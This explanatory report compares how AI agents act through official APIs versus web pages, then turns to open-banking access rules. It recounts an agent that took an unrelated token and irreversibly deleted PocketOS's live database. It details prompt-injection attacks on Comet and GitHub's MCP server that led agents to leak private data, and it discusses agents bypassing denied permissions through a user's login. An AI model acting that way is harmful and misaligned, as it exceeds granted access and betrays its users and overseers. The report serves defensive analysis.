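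When a connector fails partway through a task that changes something, the agent should check what happened before trying another route. If the connection drops just after Shopify accepts a cancellation request, for instance, the agent gets an error even though the order may still be cancelled. Retrying on the website would probably do no harm here, since an order can't be cancelled twice, but retrying a payment or refund could move the money twice.

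### What the behaviour documents require

The help pages describe products. Laboratories also publish documents on how their models should behave in general, and a rule about permission would probably appear there.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, addresses the problem most directly. It lists denied permissions, failed tests and confirmation steps that cause delay as obstacles Claude may meet while working on its own. Anthropic warns Claude against convincing itself that a safeguard doesn't apply, and would much rather it report that it can't do the task than get around the safeguard.

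Under its constitution, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build on Claude and from users. It treats instructions from any other source, including web pages and tool results, as information to weigh. This includes a platform's terms of service, unless Anthropic, the business or the user tells Claude to follow them. But Anthropic also wants Claude to act like a conscientious professional, who follows relevant policies and laws and doesn't harm third parties for a client. Claude should therefore give some weight to a site's ban on agents, though the constitution doesn't make the ban binding.

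OpenAI's rules on scope would stop many unwelcome fallbacks. The agent must keep to the agreed scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. It should minimise side effects, which include expanding permissions to systems or data, and must not make accumulating credentials a goal. It needs explicit authorisation to hack or deceive. The August 2026 update doesn't appear to have changed much of this. The main changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about what the model can do.

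But the scope is an agreement between the user and the agent, and the platform isn't a party to it. OpenAI also gives text from tools no authority by default. This protects the user from prompt injection, but it means a notice that agents must leave has no more authority than a product description on the same page.

A platform's wishes can still matter indirectly. OpenAI wants its models to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when interpreting instructions, and to choose approaches that cause little disruption to people other than the user. Its highest-level rules also require models to avoid breaking the law, but breaching a website's terms isn't always illegal, so that rule doesn't require models to obey every ban on agents.

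Microsoft published its own draft code of conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide the development of models from 2027. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the company's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The provisions most relevant to fallbacks appear in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026): a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and human control ranks above finishing the job.

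That is the clearest instruction of the three, but its scope depends on whose rules it covers. If it covers only the limits set by Microsoft, the customer and the user, an agent must not work around a missing OAuth scope but could still use a shop's website against the shop's terms. If it also covers the platform's rules, the agent must follow the shop's terms too. Under the second reading, Microsoft would be the only one of the three to treat a platform's terms as binding on the model.

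Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also has no effect on behaviour yet. When Microsoft published it, the draft was open to public consultation and hadn't been used in training. It covers the company's own models, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a Microsoft agent running on another company's model.

### A connector that returns "permission denied"

Suppose a support worker at an online shop asks Claude to cancel a customer's order. The shop's Shopify connector has a token that can read orders but lacks the write_orders scope. Claude finds the order, requests the cancellation and gets the reply "permission denied". The worker is also signed in to the shop's admin site in Chrome, where the order's cancel button works for their account.

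Anthropic's published order doesn't settle what Claude should do when a connector exists but can't cancel orders. Under the numbered steps, Claude uses the browser when there isn't a connector for the tool it needs, and here there is one. But the same help page describes screen control as being for cases where Claude lacks "a connector or tool for what you need", which arguably includes this one.

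The browser's safeguards might not catch the problem either. Claude asks for approval on the first visit to a site, so it won't ask again if the worker approved the admin site last week. The safety check compares the click with the request, and the worker did request a cancellation. Both safeguards test whether Claude is doing what the user wants and aren't designed to detect that the shop's owner may have wanted something else.

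The owner may have left out write_orders on purpose, so that an agent could look up orders but only a person could cancel them, or whoever set up the connector may have forgotten it. Claude can't tell which from the error message. But if the shop had never installed a connector, that would be little evidence of whether anyone objected to an agent cancelling orders, and Claude could use the admin page as long as the platform and the shop allowed agents there.

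Falling back after a refusal is different from falling back after finding no tool, because a refusal may mean that someone decided this agent should not take this action. If Claude then uses the worker's login, it replaces the limited access the shop gave the agent with the much wider access the shop gave a person. The owner could remove any scope from the token, and the agent could still do the same things through Chrome.

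One could reasonably object that the worker is allowed to cancel orders and has asked Claude to cancel this one, and that nobody would complain if the worker pressed the button themselves. This objection is persuasive when the worker also set up the connector, because the person who made the limit can lift it. It is weaker when the owner made the limit, because the worker can't waive the owner's decision, and many businesses let an employee do things that they wouldn't let a program do in that employee's name.

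Claude can easily find out by telling the worker that the connector isn't allowed to cancel orders, linking to the order's page and suggesting asking the owner to add the scope. The worker can then cancel the order on that page in a few seconds. In this example, the constitution and Microsoft's draft both support reporting the refusal. OpenAI's scope rule does too, if the worker and the agent agreed that the agent would use only the connector.

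Errors differ in what they imply and in who can put them right:

| What the agent finds | What it probably means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No connector for the service | Nobody has built or installed one | Use the page, if the platform permits agents there |
| A connector without the needed function | A gap, or a deliberate omission | Check the documentation for a permitted page |
| A timeout or server error | A fault, though the action may have gone through | Check the result, then retry or use a permitted page |
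| "Too many requests" | The platform limits how fast programs may call | Wait |
| An expired sign-in | The user's earlier consent has lapsed | Ask the user to sign in again |
| A missing scope | Someone withheld the permission or forgot it | Report it to the user, who may need to ask an administrator |
| A block on agents | The platform or an administrator has decided | Stop and report it |

A platform's documentation can clear up doubt about a function missing from the API, as Shopify's does by pointing to the order's status page for returns. A limit on requests is easier to misread because it looks like a technical fault. An agent trying to finish quickly could get around it by opening the website, but that would defeat a limit the platform set on purpose.

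Web servers can also disguise a refusal. Under the HTTP standard, the status code for a refused request is 403, but a server may instead return 404, "not found", to hide that something exists. GitHub's API does this for private projects that the caller has no right to see. An agent that treats every 404 as a missing tool, and looks for the same project through the user's browser, may get around a refusal without recognising it.

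An agent could avoid such mistakes by asking about every error, but OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. An agent that asks permission each time it finds no connector would soon teach its user to click "yes" without reading, even when the question is about a refusal.

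## A deleted database and hidden instructions: oversight and reversibility by each route

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. The agent used a single request to the official API of Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. The strict rule, under which an agent must use the official API or stop, would have allowed that request.

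Developers often assume that the official API is safer as well as faster, and Ping Identity's *Computer-Using Agents (CUAs)* lists the usual reasons for thinking it safer. An agent that calls APIs has its own identity, narrow permissions that the server can enforce, and tokens that soon expire. An agent that operates a screen signs in as a person would, can then do most of what the account allows, and may stay signed in for a long time. Ping Identity sells software for managing logins and permissions, but its comparison fairly describes well-built systems. The PocketOS agent also used an API, but with broad access, a long-lived token and an identity borrowed from another job.

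### Nine seconds

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on the social network X the next day. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same date for the deletion.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage in which Railway keeps a customer's data. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had made that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a volumeDelete request with the ID of the volume that held the live production database, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds.

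Railway's account agrees on the main points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the API treated its request like one from any script. The API had no confirmation step, and any program with a valid token could make a deletion that took effect immediately and could not be undone. The same deletion on Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, could be undone for 48 hours.

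The backups seemed to have gone too. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and quoted its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental offices that had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

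Railway had other copies. Abdelwahab said it keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, ABC News, 2026) reported that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of their getting in touch. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduced Crane's announcement of the recovery, dated 27 April.

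Those 30 minutes came about two days after the deletion. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether recovery was possible. The database turned out to be recoverable, but too late to help on Saturday. An undo that nobody can find, or that takes two days, protects a business much less than one that users can trigger with a button.

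Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. Press coverage emphasized this "confession", but the agent wrote it after the event, and it may not describe what led to the deletion. The deletion request is better evidence. It identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, with nothing to show that the volume held live data.

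The rule, as the agent quoted it, covered "destructive/irreversible git commands", which manage versions of code. Deleting a volume through a hosting company's API is far more destructive but isn't a git command. Crane concluded that instructions in a prompt are only advisory and that the platform has to enforce the limits. That seems right, but the agent also failed when it searched for a token. It should have stopped at that point, before it had a route to choose, under both OpenAI's rule against accumulating credentials and Anthropic's preference for reporting an obstacle.

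### A token made for web domains

Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted a fully permission API token". According to Crane, nobody granted the agent that token, and nothing on Railway's site warned that a token made for domains could delete a database. Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one gave full control.

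Abdelwahab's reply is partly persuasive, because Railway did have narrower tokens. Its *Public API* still lists the same four kinds. The last column is an inference about what each kind could have done in PocketOS's case.

| Token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the live volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if the volume was in that workspace |
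| Project | One environment in one project | Not if it was made for staging |
| OAuth | What the user grants an outside app | Not without an admin scope |

Crane was therefore wrong about environments and resources but had a point about operations. In the Railway support forum thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, started by brezzy1337, an employee explained that an OAuth token needs an admin scope to delete things, while personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely". On the same forum, mariocodesforfun asked for read-only access and learned that a token inherits its user's access. Another customer later asked in that thread for a read-only token, for peace of mind when using AI agents.

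The difference matters because the token was for managing web domains. Domains usually belong to the live service, so even a careful developer might have given the domain script a project token for production. That token couldn't have affected other projects, but it could probably still have deleted the production volume. The agent couldn't have deleted the volume with a token that could only change domains.

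This is the principle of least privilege: a program should have only the access its task requires. An API makes this possible but not automatic. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token page hadn't made clear which kind of token to choose, so the easiest choice was one with too much access. People choose tokens once, in a hurry, and then leave them in files for years.

Limits on people's access also don't always apply to their programs. Railway lets a company sort its staff into access groups that see only certain projects, but warns that turning this on "does not change what a workspace token can reach". An administrator could block an employee from a project while the employee's agent still has a token that opens it. OAuth avoids more of these mistakes because the user chooses which workspaces or projects to share when giving consent and, according to Railway, the app never gets more access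 than the user has.

### Stopping an action before it happens

A website can show a confirmation page before an irreversible action. The page works partly by informing the person, for example by naming what will be deleted, and partly by slowing them down. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), which announced the company's fix, noted that "a human hesitates before a bad command."

An agent clicking through the same page gets the information but hesitates only if its developer has made it do so. Some of the protection people associate with web pages therefore comes from the people using them. Working by mouse and keyboard does slow an agent down, and the browser tasks that Bechard and colleagues timed took around two minutes on average. A supervisor who is watching would have time to step in.

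Crane wanted destructive requests to require a confirmation "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent", and suggested typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. But an agent can type a name as easily as it can send an ID. Email isn't safe if the agent can read the user's inbox, as browser agents often can. A prompt on the user's phone is a stronger check if the agent can't read or answer messages there.

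An API can offer a dry run, in which the server reports what a request would change without changing it. Railway's dashboard has a similar feature called staged changes, which lists a user's edits to a project as differences and applies them only when the user presses deploy. Railway's own chat agent has to stage every destructive operation. A dry run of the PocketOS request could have returned the volume's name and the service that was using it. But a dry run helps a confused agent only if the agent reads the result, and it won't stop an agent determined to make the change unless someone else has to approve it.

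Software companies have started to treat agents differently from human users. Prisma, which makes a tool for managing databases, used to warn developers that all their data would be lost, then go ahead if they typed "y". Its tool now refuses the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a human consents. Prisma says this isn't enough and that the system should make such actions impossible to start. It presents Prisma 8 as designed that way. Safeguards that depend on detecting agents are weak because an agent that sends a plain web request, as the PocketOS agent did, may look like any other script.

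### Undoing it, repeating it and cutting off access

Railway changed its API within a week. When someone deletes a volume through the API, the deletion now becomes final after 48 hours, as on the dashboard, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. Programmers call this soft deletion, because the system marks the data as deleted and hides it but keeps it for a while.

The two routes used to differ because Railway had built the delay into the path its human customers used but not into volumeDelete, which Cooper described as a legacy endpoint. The difference had little to do with the dashboard being a web page, since Railway's documentation says the dashboard runs on the same API that the company offers to outsiders.

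Soft deletion also helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a volume at five on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours run out at five on Sunday, before most offices reopen. And it works only for things the platform still controls. A shop could hold a cancellation for an hour before acting on it, but soft deletion can't undo a message that a stranger has already read.

An agent can also do damage by repeating an action. If it retries a payment because the reply got lost, it could pay twice. An idempotency key, a unique code that the program creates and attaches to the request, prevents this. The server stores the key with the result, and if a second request arrives with the same key, it returns the first result instead of paying again. The program has to reuse the key when it retries and create a new one for a new payment.

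Not every API has such keys. According to Railway's documentation, programs may retry a request that changes something only if they received no response, and they should not assume the request will take effect exactly once. Most Railway requests name the thing they act on, so repeating one usually has the same result. For example, repeating a request to delete a volume still leaves it deleted, but repeating a request to create a service might create a second one.

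An agent also has to read the reply correctly. When Railway refuses a request for lack of permission, it returns the status code 200, which normally means success. The refusal appears in the reply's list of errors, under a code for an internal server error. An agent that checks only the status would report a deletion that never happened, while one that checks only the error code might mistake the refusal for a server fault and try again.

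On a web page, the site has to prevent double payments itself, for instance by disabling the button after the first click. An agent looking at a frozen screen can't tell whether its click registered. It can check the order history, which is slower but often works.

Another advantage of tokens is that their owner can revoke them. Crane could have cancelled the domain token without losing access to the account. With a browser agent, the nearest equivalent is to end its session or change the password, which on many sites also signs the person out. Revoking a token stops later requests but doesn't undo earlier ones.

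### What a supervisor can see afterwards

The best evidence for the value of API logs comes from a later and larger incident at Railway, where an attacker used AI agents to break into the company's own systems. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker obtained a credential that Railway's build servers used. The credential was meant only for finishing builds, but an internal system accepted it as a trusted client and let the attacker read data from other customers' builds. As at PocketOS, the credential allowed more than its owners thought.

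An alert about unusual API calls reached the engineer on duty at 13:58 on 20 October, six and a half hours after the break-in. The engineer traced the calls to the credential, and from there to the build where the attacker had got in. The team could reconstruct the requests the attacker had made with the credential from the logs. They replaced it that afternoon.

By then the attacker had copied Railway's source code and used it to find another way in. Railway didn't shut the attacker out until the next morning, and that evening it cancelled every user session and token. The attacker had obtained and decrypted secrets from as many as 100,000 workspaces, 1.85% of the total. Logs made the investigation possible, but they didn't prevent the theft, and an undo period can't reverse the copying of data.

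Logs record the credential used for each request. The agent at PocketOS used the token for web domains, so someone reading only the log might have thought that Crane's domain script had deleted the database. Each agent needs its own token if people reading the log are to distinguish its requests from those of a script or a person. A browser agent likewise needs its own account, because if it uses its owner's login, its actions appear in the history under the owner's name.

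A log of API calls contains each exact request, and software can search thousands of calls for every deletion. But a supervisor asked to approve volumeDelete for an ID starting "3d2c42fb" would have learned no more than the agent knew. A screenshot of the dashboard might have shown the project's name and the word "production". People can understand screenshots more easily, but changes are harder to count from them, which is why Bechard and colleagues could count unrequested changes only for their API agent.

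A log that includes names would be better than either. An API client could look up the volume's name before it asks for approval, and a browser agent could record the web requests that its clicks send. Developers have to build these features, though, and an approval screen that shows only an ID is less work.

### Instructions hidden in a web page

Nobody attacked the PocketOS agent. A prompt injection is a deliberate attempt to make an agent act against its user, and safeguards that prevent accidental mistakes may not stop it.

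In August 2025, the browser company Brave published *Agentic Browser Security*, in which Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Brave was building its own browsing agent, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. In the attack, a user opened a Reddit discussion and asked Comet for a summary. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet passed the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address, had Perplexity send a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

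The user had asked only for a summary. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data on another. It gave no protection here, because the agent moved between Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail as the user could, with all the user's logins.

Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and issued a first fix, which Brave found incomplete. Brave's tests in mid-August suggested that the problem was gone, but after publication Brave found that some of it remained. Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* mentions several further disclosures that showed Comet was not a special case, and says that OpenAI adopted some of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes University of Washington researchers' tests of seven agentic browsers. In four of them,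 an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites.

A supervisor would have had trouble spotting the Comet attack in a screenshot, because the spoiler tag hid the instructions from people but not from the model. A record of the text the model received would have included them. The later steps were easier to spot, since an agent asked for a summary has no reason to open Gmail.

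### Instructions hidden in a tool's reply

Three months before Brave's report, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated much the same thing through an official connector. GitHub stores and manages software projects, and its MCP server lets agents read and change them. Each project's files are in a public or private repository, and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one.

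The researchers posted an issue with planted instructions on a test user's public repository. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted text, fetched information from the user's private repositories and put it into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

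GitHub's server had worked as designed, and the user had allowed the agent to take each of the steps. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, stressed that the server's code had no bug and that GitHub couldn't solve the problem with a patch. A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do, but an attacker can still string together permitted actions in a harmful order. The GitHub case is therefore a good reason to doubt Abdelwahab's claim that Railway's MCP server has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

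Asking for approval didn't help much either. The Claude app asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but many had chosen "Always Allow" and stopped watching. Even an attentive user would have seen separate requests to list issues, read a repository, and then propose a change. Programmers do all of these every day, and the harm came from doing them in sequence. Any check that covers one action at a time has this weakness, including the approvals that Claude asks for app by app.

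Invariant Labs instead proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has opened the public repository, the rule blocks calls to private ones. A simpler remedy is to give the agent a token that covers only the public repository. Either would have stopped this attack without anyone having to recognise the planted text.

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This blocks a common and harmful kind of leak, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the one Invariant Labs demonstrated, because salary information doesn't resemble a password or token.

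Both attacks needed three things: text from a stranger, access to private information and a way to send that information out. The browser provided all three because the user was signed in to several sites, and the connector did because one token covered public and private repositories. A user could have removed one of the three by giving the agent a browser with no logins or a token for one repository. Someone who links an agent to email, files and GitHub through three separate connectors combines all three again, even if each connector has sensible limits.

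Web pages expose an agent to content from more strangers than APIs do. Anthropic points out that every page, embedded document, advertisement and script that a browser loads could carry malicious instructions, and that a browser agent can respond with many kinds of action. A reply from an order API might contain a date, a price and a status, which leave an attacker little room to insert instructions. But some APIs also return text written by strangers, such as the bug reports in GitHub's replies, where an attacker has plenty of room to do so.

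### How often the attacks work now

Both demonstrations are old for this field, and models have become much harder to fool. In February 2026, Anthropic published separate results for different settings with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database two months later. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, an attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

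If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 95% of the time, and almost always within 200. The actual success rate stayed below 80%, which suggests that some test situations were very hard to break and others fairly easy. An attacker who can try many pages on many users will find the easy ones.

By July, the browser figure had dropped to zero. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most at resisting prompt injection when coding, using a computer and browsing.

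A score of zero out of 129 doesn't rule out successful attacks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that an agent will meet, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce that score one time in twenty. Real attackers also look for attacks that the sample left out. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security vendor and designed the attacks to succeed, so its results are better evidence that such attacks are possible than that they are common.

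The February figures compare a restricted coding environment with a whole graphical interface, and access and tasks also differed, so they do not establish that the official route is safer. A fair test would plant the same text somewhere such as a product review, have one agent read it on the shop's page and another through the shop's API, and give both the same power to act. The GitHub attack gives little reason to expect that an API would make planted text harmless.

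Better resistance to prompt injection also wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion. There was no planted text, and a model that ignored every injection could still have guessed wrongly about a volume.

### Safeguards of the route and safeguards of the setup

Railway fixed the problem by adding an undo period to its API without changing the interface, so the missing undo had been a configuration choice rather than an inherent limit of APIs. Someone could likewise have added or removed most of the protections in these incidents without switching the agent between an API and a web page.

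| Safeguard | Through an API | On a web page | Who can add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo period | If the platform delays the action | If the platform delays the action | Platform |
| Confirmation | If someone builds in a pause | Often there, but an agent can click it | Platform or agent's developer |
| Narrow access | By operation, where such scopes exist | By account role, where such roles exist | Platform, then account owner |
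| Separate identity | A token for each agent | An account for each agent | Account owner, if the platform allows it |
| Protection from double actions | Idempotency keys | Checks built into the page | Platform |
| Backups elsewhere | Independent of the route | Independent of the route | Platform or account owner |

The ability to limit what an agent can do comes closest to being a real advantage of APIs. Each request is for one operation, so the server can let an agent read orders but not cancel them. Websites can also restrict access, though. On Railway, a company can invite a member with a restricted role. An agent signed in as that member would be restricted on the dashboard, and also in the API because tokens inherit their user's access. Businesses can often set this up, but shoppers usually can't, because a shop gives every customer the same level of access.

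Two differences seem to come from the route itself. A page is designed for people, so it tends to show what an action will affect, which helps anyone who has to approve it. A page also brings in more text from strangers, which attackers can use to hide instructions. An API reply can be short and plain, but it can also leave out the word "production", which would tell the approver that a live database is at risk. Developers can reduce both differences with deliberate work.

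The person who sends the agent controls only part of this. PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token and kept backups with another company, but it couldn't have added an undo period to Railway's API. It could only have used the dashboard, which already had one in April 2026 and was therefore the better place to delete a volume. Before taking an action that is hard to reverse, an agent should check which routes let it be undone. An undo period may be a good reason to use the page even when the platform has an official API.

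## Banking data: from shared passwords to required APIs

An agent can use an official API only if the platform has built one and lets the agent use it. At first, banks did neither for outside apps, so the apps signed in with customers' passwords to read their accounts. European and British authorities later required banks to give apps a better way to access accounts. In the United States, many banks have built APIs without any enforceable requirement to do so, and the largest of them now charges for access.

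### Signing in as the customer

Yodlee, an American company founded in 1999, showed people the balances of all their accounts on one page. Budgeting apps such as Mint and payment apps that needed to confirm an account number or a balance came later. Many of them relied on a data aggregator, a company that connects many apps to many banks. Plaid is now one of the largest.

The customer typed a bank username and password into the app. The aggregator stored them, and its software signed in to the bank's website, often several times a day, to copy balances and transactions from the pages. In banking, people call this screen scraping. Because it needed no agreement from the banks, an app could support thousands of them.

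A shared password gave an app far more access than it needed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, called the practice "still common but risky" in 2024 and objected that third parties could use passwords to take data "indiscriminately". At many banks, software that could read a balance could also send payments. A customer who wanted to cut off one app had to change the password, which cut off all the others too. Plaid, which denied wrongdoing, paid $58 million to settle claims that it had collected more data than it needed and had made its login screens look like the banks' own.

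It was also unclear who would pay after a theft. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, warned shareholders in April 2016 that if a rogue employee at an aggregator used a customer's passcode to steal, the customer, not the bank, would bear the loss. Dimon had a commercial reason to raise this, since aggregators supplied JPMorgan's competitors. But responsibility was hard to establish, because a bank that receives the right password has little evidence of who typed it.

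Scraping also broke often. A redesigned page, or a new security step such as a code sent by text message, could stop the aggregator's software from working until somebody rewrote it. Banks caused some of the failures. In November 2015, the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo had disrupted the flow of data to sites such as Mint.

### The duty to provide access in Europe

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has applied since January 2018. If a customer consents, it lets a firm read any payment account the customer can use online, or start a payment from it. The bank has to cooperate even if it has no contract with the firm, so it has no easy way to charge for access. The firm behind any program that uses this access must first register with a financial regulator or get a licence.

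In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority went further, ordering nine of the biggest banks in 2017, including Barclays, HSBC and Nationwide, to build APIs to a common standard. It had concluded that the biggest banks didn't have to compete hard enough for customers. The nine also had to pay for a body, now called Open Banking Limited, to develop the standard. Open banking is the usual term for systems that let customers give outside firms access to their accounts.

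Customers approve a budgeting app through OAuth, which gives the app a token instead of the customer's password. The customer can then revoke one app's access without affecting the others. The app also presents a digital certificate with each request to prove which firm it belongs to.

Customers normally have to approve each payment separately, for a particular amount and payee. A variable recurring payment would suit an agent better, because the customer approves limits once, such as a maximum per payment and per month, and the app can then make payments within them. The nine British banks must offer this for moving money between a customer's own accounts, known as sweeping.

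### When the bank's API falls short

A duty to build an API does little good if the bank builds a bad one. The technical standards for PSD2, which have applied since September 2019, therefore require the API to be as available and perform as well as the interface the bank gives its own customers. A bank can't justify a poor API unless its customers get equally poor service. It must also set targets for the API at least as strict as those for its website or app, and publish the results every quarter.

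If five requests in a row get no answer within 30 seconds, the outside firm may presume that the API is down and fall back on the bank's customer pages until it recovers. Unlike in the old kind of scraping, the firm has to identify itself, keep a log and take only the data its service needs. A regulator can excuse a bank from providing this fallback if the bank's API meets the standards, has been in wide use for at least three months and gets its faults fixed promptly. If the API then fails those conditions for more than two weeks, the regulator must withdraw the exemption, and the bank has two months to provide the fallback.

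European law has thus turned the rule of using the official API where one exists, and the page otherwise, into a working procedure. It treats an API as unavailable when it fails to respond, and permits use of the page until the fault is fixed. A message such as "this customer's consent has expired" is a response, so it does not permit use of the bank's web pages.

Banks could still make the official route unpleasant. In June 2020, the European Banking Authority published an opinion on obstacles banks were creating, such as making customers prove their identity more than once or type in a long account number by hand. A bank could meet every speed target and still drive customers away with its consent screens.

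### Billions of calls a month

In June 2026, the nine British banks handled 2.81 billion API calls and 40.16 million payments (Open Banking Limited, 2026). Of those payments, 7.73 million were recurring transfers between a customer's accounts. By late July, the totals since launch had passed one billion payments and 100 billion API calls (Lagonsin, 2026).

Open Banking Limited's *Open banking in 2025* reports 16.5 million user connections in December 2025, up 36%. In June 2026 there were 18.81 million, down 4.2% from May. A customer who links several apps can be counted more than once.

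In September, 99.52% of calls succeeded, and the average response took 327 milliseconds. The 0.48% that failed came to about 14 million calls. June's availability was 99.35% as a simple average, equivalent to nearly five hours of downtime that month. The weighted average, which gives more importance to endpoints that receive more calls, was 99.80%, or about an hour and a half of downtime, according to Open Banking Limited's *API performance*.

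Individual banks also have to publish figures, according to Turkish Bank UK's *Availability and Performance Statistics*. Their definitions leave some room for slow service. For example, TSB's *Open Banking Channel Performance* (2025) counts the API as unavailable when a request takes 30 seconds or more. But some banks' APIs are faster than their websites. Cater Allen's *Our performance* (2026) reports that the small British bank's API took 352 to 477 milliseconds to return payment information in the third quarter of 2026, while its internet banking took 1,391 to 1,505. Santander's *Our performance and availability* (2026) shows error rates falling from 0.26% in April to 0.02% in June, against a benchmark of 0.50%.

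The banks report these figures themselves, and the figures count API calls rather than finished tasks. A successful call can return less than the customer would see on the page, and the figures exclude customers who gave up at the consent screen. Still, the banks, which were required to build APIs, have kept them running at a scale far beyond any of the agent benchmarks, and the APIs are no slower than the pages they replaced.

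### The American rule that nobody enforces

Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gave Americans a right to their financial data and left the details to the CFPB. The bureau finished its rule in October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule covered banks with at least $850 million in assets, along with certain other companies, and required them to share 24 months of transactions with third parties the customer had authorised. Banking Dive reported that an app would have had to renew its permission every year. The largest banks had until 1 April 2026 to comply.

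The CFPB banned fees for this access. It also required each bank's API to respond properly to at least 99.5% of requests each month, close to what British banks achieve. A bank couldn't meet its duty to provide access by letting apps scrape its site with customers' passwords.

Banking groups sued on the day the CFPB issued the rule. On 29 October 2025, Danny Reeves, a federal judge in Kentucky, barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished reconsidering it. He found that the banks would probably win. Reeves read Section 1033 as giving access to the consumer or to someone with duties like a trustee's, and not to commercial third parties, according to PYMNTS's *Court Halts CFPB's Open Banking Rule as Banks, FinTechs Await Rewrite*. He also questioned the rule's ban on fees.

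If that narrow reading survives, a company that runs a personal agent might have no right to a customer's bank data, even when the customer asks the bank to share it. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual, but Congress had people and firms in mind, not software. People also want personal agents to do more than read data, but JPMorgan has ruled out letting outside AI agents move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

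The CFPB, under new leadership, had already called its own rule unlawful in court, and it then decided to rewrite it. CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* lists the four questions it opened in August 2025: who counts as a consumer's representative, whether banks may charge, how to weigh the security risks, and how to weigh the privacy risks. The bureau considered a quicker procedure but returned to a full rulemaking in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). A federal appeals court paused the litigation in March.

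By 5 August, the Trump administration was reviewing a new proposal, according to *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026). It was still under review in October, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from Bloom Credit, which sells data services to banks. The public had not seen the text by then. In June, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* reported that the CFPB intended to let banks charge for requests after answering a certain number for free.

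The 2024 rule remains in the federal code. The injunction binds only the CFPB, so state attorneys general might argue that they can enforce the rule themselves. New York legislators have introduced bills that would ban fees and extend the right to small businesses' accounts, but as of October the bills were still in committee.

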